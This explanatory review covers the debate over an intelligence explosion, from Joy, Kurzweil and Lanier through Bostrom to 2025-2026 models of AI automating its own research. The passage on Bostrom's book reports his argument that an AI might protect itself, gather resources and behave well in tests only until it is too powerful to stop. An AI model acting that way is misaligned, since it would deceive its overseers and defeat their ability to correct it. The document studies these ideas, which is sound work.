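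Joy accepted the forecast but disputed that the outcome would be good. He had expected progress in chips to reach physical limits in about 2010, but recent work on molecular electronics had persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. By 2030, he expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day, which he thought might be enough to build an intelligent robot. From there it would be a small step to robots that make improved copies of themselves.

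Joy's main fear was self-replication, which robots would share with engineered organisms and microscopic machines. A bomb goes off once, but something that copies itself can get out of control after a single accident. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and large facilities, whereas small groups might be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Joy had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, with limited success, and concluded that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things. He also thought the physicists at Los Alamos had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered largely because the project had built up momentum.

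Joy called for "relinquishment," meaning that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. The two agreed that the machines were possible. When they appeared together on panels, Kurzweil usually ended up defending Joy against scientists who said the dangers were a century away.

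Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked the premise that Joy and Kurzweil shared. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) described what he called "cybernetic totalism," whose followers believed that people are only patterns of information and that computers would overwhelm them in about 2020. Lanier objected that people would have to write the program that starts computers designing their own successors, and he saw no evidence that they could. He thought believers got around this by hoping that programs would somehow evolve by themselves. They were also reasoning about ideal computers, he argued, while real ones break for obscure reasons and get stuck with old design decisions that are impractical to undo. He joked that the likelier future was a "Planet of Help Desks," a line that the Los Angeles Times recalled in *Jaron Lanier*.

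Lanier's second argument was that a machine can pass the Turing test either because it has become more intelligent or because the judge has become less intelligent. He thought the latter was already happening, and gave the example of Americans who took out unnecessary loans to raise the credit ratings that crude programs calculated for them. This objection is still useful against any claim that rests on people's impressions of a machine, but it is weaker where the machine's answers can be checked, as in mathematics.

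Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, answered that software was improving too. A speech recognition program cost $5,000 and had a vocabulary of 1,000 words in 1985, while one sold in 2000 cost $50 and had a vocabulary of 100,000. The example shows that a program for a known task can get much better and cheaper, but Lanier had asked for a program that could do a programmer's job, and neither man could point to one.

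Lanier's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) questioned whether the longer trend lines, which run from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, were real trends or only lines drawn through an arbitrary choice of milestones. In his 2005 book Kurzweil responded to this kind of criticism by combining fifteen lists of milestones from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The intervals between milestones shrank in much the same way on all of them. But combining lists does not remove a bias that their compilers share. People know far more about recent events and divide them more finely, so almost any list of milestones gets denser toward the present. Theodore Modis, the physicist who had merged the lists into 28 clusters, later rejected Kurzweil's conclusion and argued that the acceleration was the first half of an S-curve. The data on computing speed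 are much less open to the objection about choosing milestones, because they come from measurements.

### What engineers and AI researchers thought, 2008 to 2011

By the mid-2000s a movement had formed around the idea, with mailing lists, conferences and Yudkowsky's research institute. The idea's nickname, "the Rapture for nerds," comes from a character in a 1998 novel by Ken MacLeod, according to the SF Encyclopedia. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the largest professional association for electrical engineers, published a special issue on the singularity.

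Most of its contributors were skeptical. The science journalist John Horgan argued in "The Consciousness Conundrum" that neuroscientists did not know how the brain encodes information, so nobody could copy a brain by 2030. He called the singularity a religious vision. The physicist Richard Jones criticized Kurzweil's plan to send tiny robots through the bloodstream. At that scale, surfaces stick together and constant bombardment by molecules shakes everything, so machines with miniature gears would work poorly. Both criticisms are serious problems for Kurzweil's program, but they don't affect Good's argument, which doesn't depend on copying a brain or putting robots in the blood.

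The magazine also polled well-known technologists. Gordon Moore, whose observation about transistors had inspired many of the forecasts, said he did not expect a singularity, at least not for a long time. Jeff Hawkins, who had designed the PalmPilot and then turned to brain research, expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps soon, but no runaway growth. He argued that intelligence depends on experience and training as well as design, and that exponential growth uses up resources exponentially.

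Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky online later that year, gave the most favorable assessment in the issue, based on economic history. He estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years after the invention of farming and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. If machines that could replace human workers caused another jump of similar size, the economy would double in somewhere between a week and a month. Hanson's argument doesn't require any single machine to improve itself. Its weakness is that it extrapolates from two or three transitions, the earliest of which left no economic statistics.

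In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened a panel of established AI researchers to assess the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Bart Selman of Cornell University was co-chair, and the members included Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Manuela Veloso. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

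The panel's interim report, released that August, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. According to the report, the public and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked nearer problems. But the panelists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and work out how likely its different versions were. The report gave no calculation to support its skepticism, so it is mainly a record of what leading researchers believed three years before neural networks began to transform their field.

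Many people got a quite different message from the headlines. John Markoff of *The New York Times* broke the story in July, before the report was out, under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man." He explained in the article that the group had discounted the idea of a centralized superintelligence, and the worries he reported were mostly about crime, jobs and machines that imitate people. Horvitz told him that technologists were offering "almost religious visions" and that the field had to respond. A week later London's *Sunday Times* ran a headline about scientists fearing a revolt by killer robots. Horvitz remained doubtful for years and told the BBC in 2015 that he did not think people would lose control of AI. In September 2026 he co-signed the warning by Chan and colleagues that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

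Kurzweil's fame peaked in February 2011, when *TIME* put his forecast on its cover. In *2045* (2011), Lev Grossman profiled him as an inventor with 39 patents and a second career as a futurist. The Week relayed the story in *TIME's report on our robotic future*, warning that the human species might be obsolete by 2045.

That October, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied in *MIT Technology Review* with "The Singularity Isn't Near." Allen had founded Microsoft with Bill Gates and paid for a large brain research institute. The two argued that Kurzweil's law was not a law of nature, since such trends can stop. The singularity would need software as capable as a mind as well as faster hardware, and they thought that writing this software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition. That understanding, they argued, was not growing exponentially, because of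 a "complexity brake." As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they find more special cases and need more specialized knowledge, so each further step takes more work. They predicted that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil answered a week later in "Don't Underestimate the Singularity." To show that software was improving, he cited a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. That is too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, so he concluded that they must come from simple rules,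 applied repeatedly and then shaped by learning.

The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a short recipe can be very hard to decipher. AI Impacts concluded that the two sides disagreed mainly about how fast the relevant understanding was growing, and that nobody had good measurements of it. Language model developers later avoided the problem by having fairly short programs learn from text, without a theory of human cognition. This counts against both Allen and Greaves's assumption that AI had to wait for such a theory and Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain. The complexity brake is more general. If each advance in AI makes the next one harder to find, the brake applies to machines doing AI research as well as to neuroscientists.

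### Bostrom, Hawking and Musk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom shifted the discussion from when superintelligence would arrive to how dangerous it might be. His *Superintelligence* (2014) made no forecast as precise as Kurzweil's, but it reported a survey he had carried out with Vincent Müller of 170 people, mostly AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Most did not expect an explosion right after that, and the median estimate was a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75 percent within thirty.

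Bostrom himself expected a faster takeoff, and he gave a formula for thinking about it:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from people. Once the machine does most of the work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear, and if it falls, growth can be hyperbolic. Bostrom suspected that recalcitrance might be low at the critical stage, because a machine that had learned to read could quickly absorb everything people had written, and its owners could buy it more hardware. The formula clarifies the disagreement but cannot settle it, because recalcitrance is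 unknown.

Most of the book is about what a superintelligent machine would do. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent machine could have a trivial aim such as making paper clips. Almost any aim would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. It might also behave well only until it was too powerful to stop, so good behavior in tests would prove little. The argument does not depend on Kurzweil's curves or on any date, so criticisms of either did not refute it.

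Famous readers helped make the book a best seller. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes." In October he told an audience at MIT that developing AI was like "summoning the demon." The physicist Stephen Hawking had already warned in May, in a newspaper article written with three other scientists, that the creation of AI might be the last great event in human history. In December he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race." He gave essentially the same reason as Good, and added that slow biological evolution would keep humans from catching up. Neither man offered new evidence, but they reached many more people than Good or Vinge had.

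Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, who had sat on Horvitz's panel, said in March 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. But Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, recommended Bostrom's book on his blog in February 2015 and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That December he and Musk responded to such fears by helping to launch OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that set out to build advanced AI for the benefit of everyone.

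## The view that an explosion is near

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues published the most prominent statement of the case that an intelligence explosion may be near. The 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. They argue that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion and that the evidence so far fits it, though they do not predict that one will happen. They also argue that AI systems are on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

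Clark (2026) had gone further in May. He wrote in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, that he now believed AI research would become automated from end to end. He called this "a reluctant view" because the implications were "so large that I feel dwarfed by them." He thought it would lead to "a nearly-impossible-to-forecast future," which is close to what Vinge meant by a singularity.

### Millions of AI researchers

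The argument starts with the small number of researchers, only thousands, who work on the most advanced AI. But a company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that number for OpenAI alone, which has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion pieces of text a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 pieces in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the daily output of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

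This calculation assumes that a system as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered the possibility that it would cost far more. The first such system might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But the cost of running a model at a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so they still expected the equivalent of millions of researchers within months or a few years.

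Chan and colleagues argue that the extra researchers would matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times as many researchers would speed progress up by the same factor, since the first thousand people presumably work on the best ideas.

The second part of the mechanism is that each generation of AI helps to build the next. Older technologies also have such loops. Engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into better computers, but people still do much of the work, so a faster computer speeds up only part of it. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up a larger share of the work that produces the next improvement. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency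 gains would multiply the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. They say the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

They also give reasons to expect companies to automate AI research before most other jobs. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, and it has many clear measures of success. The companies know this work better than other kinds, hold detailed records of it, and would gain a large advantage over their competitors by automating it. By the evaluation group METR's measure, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. They tentatively extrapolate that, if this continues, AI systems will be able to do projects that take a human expert several months by mid-2028.

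### When progress accelerates

A growing workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because the remaining improvements also get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a simple model in which a fixed stock of chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last. The table shows two cases, one in which the number of papers needed triples with each doubling and one in which it grows by half.

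| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if the number triples | Months taken | Papers needed if the number grows by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. When the number of papers needed for each doubling of efficiency triples each time, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, and progress peters out. When the number grows by half, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the model reaches infinity after eight months. If the number exactly doubled, every doubling of efficiency would take two months, and growth would be exponential.

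The returns to research, r, express this as one number. If each doubling of total research effort yields r doublings of efficiency, then one doubling of efficiency takes 1/r doublings of effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers share that work, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1).

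When r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. When r is 0.7, each takes 35 percent longer than the last, and when r is 3, each takes 63 percent as long. The table's two cases correspond to r values of about 0.6 and 1.7.

The formula is a strict test because it holds computing power fixed. If r is above 1, better software alone is enough to produce acceleration, and any extra chips would add to it.

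Eth and Davidson point out that an r below 1 would not necessarily mean slow progress. If the first doubling after full automation takes one month and r is 0.7, AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. They roughly estimate that this is comparable to the recent pace of progress from better software and more computing power combined. The gains would also build on systems that already match human experts.

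Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general model. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labor. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. After full automation, the amount of labor is proportional to the quality of the software, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises over time if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β is greater than 1. (In Ord's paper, r stands for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead. It passes 1 at the same point but is otherwise a different number.)

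They work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.4:

1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long.
2. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level.
3. The growth rate is ten times higher after about 8.5 doublings.
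4. The waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on. Nine of them add up to about 17 months.

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on the two exponents. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.4, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months, which is still an explosion. But if λ is 1 and β is still 1.01, r is slightly below 1 and progress never accelerates. The case is also near the limit of what the model can describe, since the infinite series of waits adds up to only 19 months.

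In another respect, their case is cautious because it assumes progress starts at today's pace, with no immediate speedup from replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers.

### How researchers estimate r

Nobody can yet measure r directly for AI systems that do all the research, so researchers estimate it from the record of human research. They compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown.

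In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to train a program to a given level of performance halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI measured the effort by counting the people who had published papers in the field. It found a median r of 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson collected this and several similar estimates:

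| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Programs that learn by trial and error (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, about four, is the roughest. It is the ratio of two growth rates. The median algorithm for large problems improved by 28 percent a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year. The rows for image recognition and trial-and-error learning are the most relevant, because the chess programs, logic solvers and linear programming methods mostly don't use the neural networks behind today's AI.

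Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They raised the estimates because the underlying studies leave out two sources of progress, each of which they thought might double r: improvements made after a model's main training, and entirely new abilities. Those adjustments are guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on them, since the two most relevant estimates are above 1 without them.

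Five months later, Davidson and Houlden (2025) lowered the estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They allowed for the computing power that experiments require and arrived at a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also asked how large an explosion would be, which depends on two more unknowns. The first is the immediate speedup when AI systems replace the human researchers, which they put at 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The second is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They guessed that efficiency could still increase by a factor of a million to ten thousand trillion (10¹⁶).

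Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 percent of them, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in about 20 percent at least ten years did. They defined a year of progress by the recent overall pace, about half of which came from more computing power, so software alone had to deliver six years of its usual gains to count as three years of progress. They described the exact numbers as "obviously not to be trusted" but stood by the general conclusion that progress could easily become three times as fast, might become ten times as fast, and would not become thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

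The exponents in Chan and colleagues' worked case come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 percent ranges were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last rules out a fizzle.

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Both Forethought reports rely heavily on Epoch AI's work, and Ho and Whitfill also counted authors to measure research effort. Davidson and Eth also co-wrote the September 2026 paper. If counting authors is misleading, most of the estimates are wrong in the same way.

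Chan and colleagues identify another problem that would make r look too high. The estimates cover years in which developers were also using far more computing power, and some new methods work much better at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improved large models but helped small ones relatively little. Researchers may therefore have credited software with gains that were possible only with more chips. Other errors make r look too low. For example, if one brilliant AI researcher is worth more than any number of mediocre ones, gains in ability count for more than the model assumes. Based on the evidence, r is more likely than not to be above 1, but a value of 0.8 would not be surprising.

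### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) made a more concrete argument that does not depend on r. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers on his podcast, would probably have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expected systems at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

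Progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2023, he recalls, a language model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 models could solve hardly any high school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In early 2026 they solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though perhaps only ones that nobody had seriously tried. That fall, OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians had chosen in 2000 as among the most important in their field.

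Models improved so quickly partly because a computer can check their answers and proofs, which lets them learn from practice. Patel argues that much of AI research can be checked in a similar way. Someone proposes a change to the training method, runs an experiment, and sees whether the resulting model is better.

Ord had objected that AI systems were learning to prove theorems but showed little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion, because the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities and AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so they often value a new concept more than a list of solved problems. AI companies mainly want a method that makes models better, whether or not anyone can explain it. Patel thinks most of the progress in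 AI over the past fifteen years came without much new theory.

He uses the transformer as an example. Researchers at Google published the design in 2017, but others had already identified its central idea, a way for a program to pass information between distant parts of a text. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. A system that had knowledge of every neighboring field and could keep trying combinations indefinitely might find such ideas sooner. This is plausible, but hindsight makes the invention look easier than it was. Researchers in 2015 had to guess which ideas to test, and the pieces of the transformer were mixed in with many other promising ideas that turned out not to work.

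Later that month, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gave examples of measures that AI systems could try to improve. The most basic is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others include how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Improvements on one measure often carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

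That is how Patel gets from a narrow skill to superintelligence. He admits that current systems are worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6, OpenAI's 2026 model, "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." But he expects systems that excel at AI research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3, released in 2020, and GPT-6. The systems produced by that research would then be good at video editing too.

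The analogy is strongest for small experiments, which an AI agent can run and check by the thousand, and weaker for the decisions that matter most. A computer can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty, but a company may have to spend months training a leading model to find out whether a new method works in it. Researchers can partly predict the result from smaller models, and Patel's argument depends on how well AI systems can learn to make such predictions.

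### Interviews with AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, provide some evidence of how widely researchers share this view. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who accepted, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

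The interviewers first asked how AI would speed up AI research and whether the speedup could reinforce itself. They defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. They then asked whether companies would release such systems or keep them for their own use, what the risks were, and whether any "red lines" should trigger a response from developers or governments.

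Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI systems start as coding assistants, then handle parts of a research project, and finally run the whole cycle. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, mainly because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 had some doubts about explosive growth because of technical limits, and 11 mentioned computing power as a possible constraint. Many also thought that coming up with good ideas, or telling them from bad ones, would be harder to automate than running experiments.

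Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. A former company researcher said people at these companies remembered earlier objections that had "turned out to be false." Some academics said skepticism was part of their culture, and a doctoral student said anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot." Both groups have biases. Believers are more likely to join the companies, whose investors reward bold predictions, while academics don't see the companies' unreleased models.

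Field and colleagues give two different figures on secrecy. According to their abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. In their detailed results, half of the 20 people who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep such models to themselves.

The study is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Only 14 percent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. A training program for AI safety researchers funded the work. The interviews took place a year before the mathematical results that persuaded Patel, so participants may have changed their minds since.

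### How confident its supporters are

Most people who think an explosion is near state their view as a probability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, put the chance of an AI system able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50 percent. He is very worried about superintelligence, but he cautioned readers against treating its arrival in 2027 as the baseline and told them to prepare both for that possibility and for a later arrival.

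Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the most alarming estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of it as a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows development down. Even by this estimate, it would probably not happen in that time.

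The view does not require progress to accelerate forever, or machines to become better than people at everything at once. Chan and colleagues add that even general superintelligence might not speed up other technologies much, because people would still have to run physical experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations. They say AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

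Believers and doubters can disagree less than their reputations suggest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought together *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize known for his skepticism. Patel asked how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50 percent. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, said about 20 percent. They agreed that the world needs a plan in either case.

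## The view that the feedback loop is too weak

Many people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near still expect AI to improve quickly. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology." In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress because coding assistants were making very hard engineering problems approachable. Both accept that AI helps to improve AI, but they argue that each round of improvement adds too little to drive the next.

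### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, made an early version of this argument in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes his summary that "there is no such thing as general intelligence." A brain, he argued, is one part of a larger system that includes a body, other people and a culture. Chollet thought that the environment, not the brain, currently limits how intelligent people can be. A person with Einstein's brain born in the Stone Age would not have discovered relativity, and by the same reasoning a brilliant machine could not get far ahead of the civilization around it. Chollet added that civilization already improves itself. Science is the best example, and he thought it advanced at a roughly steady pace even though the number of scientists kept growing.

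Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the blog of his Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He examined only whether Chollet's arguments were valid and did not try to prove that an explosion would happen, since a bad argument can be made for a true conclusion.

The argument from the environment understates the role of the brain, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not become a scientist. Today's AI systems also start with most of what people have written, and companies give them computers to work with. But Chollet's point about bottlenecks has lasted, and later critics have tried to quantify it.

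### How strong the loop would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published the most detailed calculation in September. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, and most of his eight co-authors are at universities. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model the loop has three links, and it sustains itself only if the strengths of the links multiply to more than 1:

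return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1.

They filled in the numbers as follows:

1. The return to research is r. Software efficiency was tripling every year according to a 2024 estimate. The staff of leading companies and the chips available for experiments were also growing about threefold a year. Since efficiency and effort grew at the same rate, r is about 1.
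2. To measure capability, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one number for each model. In past models, each doubling of the computing power used for training added about 4.5 points. They assumed that a doubling of software efficiency adds as much.
3. Nobody has measured how much each point adds to research effort. They therefore calculated what it would have to add to make the product equal 1, and got about 15 percent.

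If each point raises research effort by 15 percent, compounded, then 4.5 points double it. When r is 1, the next doubling of efficiency requires exactly this doubling of effort, so progress continues at the same speed.

They compared this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 along with its coding agent. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no boost at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point. The loop would then have a little under 60 percent of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is probably too high, because the engineers very likely overestimated their gains.

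Naam credits the same model for his chart of the loop's strength, but his estimate is much lower. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away." He bases this partly on OpenAI's figures about its own research, which he takes as evidence that the loop contributes little. If the other two links keep the values above, his estimate implies that each point on the index adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort. The 16 points between the two Claude models would then have increased research effort by about 30 to 60 percent, rather than quadrupling it.

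A simple adjustment to the engineers' figure shows how it could be that low. Labor is only one input to research, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If research effort responds to labor in proportion to that share, making people four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6, the cube root of 4. That is 3 percent per point, which would make the loop about a fifth as strong as it needs to be.

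The table shows how each case would affect the speed of progress, assuming r is 1 and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

| Case | Research effort added by each point | Research effort added by each doubling of efficiency | Time for the next doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining threshold | 15% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, from the fourfold gain | 9% | 48% | 1.35 |
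| Naam, five times too weak | 3% | 15% | 1.74 |
| Naam, ten times too weak | 1.5% | 7% | 1.87 |
| AI adds nothing to research | 0% | 0% | 2.00 |

The 9 percent estimate is close enough to the threshold that small changes could reverse the conclusion. It is an average over more than a year, and the newest models probably add more than the older ones did. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues themselves believe the loop is getting stronger, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

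The return to research is just as uncertain. According to a 2026 estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent a point. The loop would already sustain itself at 9 percent, though Naam's figures would still be two to five times too low. But research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would make r lower and the threshold higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

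Better data would narrow the range. For example, no company publishes how much it spends on running AI systems for its own research, or how that compares with its spending on people and experiments. Naam also wants more data, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could well be the next to do so.

### Garicano and Imas on the price of progress

In November 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they compared AI progress with companies' research spending and found that progress had accelerated but each unit of it had cost more than the last. They then estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which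 makes an explosion less likely.

The rising cost of progress does not by itself rule out an explosion. In Eth and Davidson's example, one can occur even though each doubling of efficiency takes more papers than the last. The disagreement is about whether the research needed for each gain grows faster than the amount of research AI systems can do. Spending records from years when people did most of the research show how fast the cost rises, but give little indication of how much work AI could contribute after full automation. Garicano and Imas's conclusion would be harder to maintain if progress became cheaper as AI took over more of the work.

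### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a steady rate. Some improvements to AI software can also yield only small gains. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, no researcher, human or machine, can make it more than twice as fast. When AI agents optimize software on their own, the gains often come quickly at first and then much more slowly. Naam argues that companies may therefore need better AI just to maintain the present pace.

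Those who expect an explosion reply that estimates of r already account for this effect, since they come from years in which ideas were getting harder to find. And unlike a better variety of wheat, better AI software adds to the research workforce.

Patel adds that people have not had time to find many of the easy improvements. In a passage Smith quotes, he says that today's systems already work at about ten times human speed. This is a good reason to expect a burst of progress but a weaker one to expect lasting acceleration, because faster researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner. The burst could still be very large. If software efficiency can improve a millionfold or more, as Davidson and Houlden guessed, researchers might not run out of improvements for a long time.

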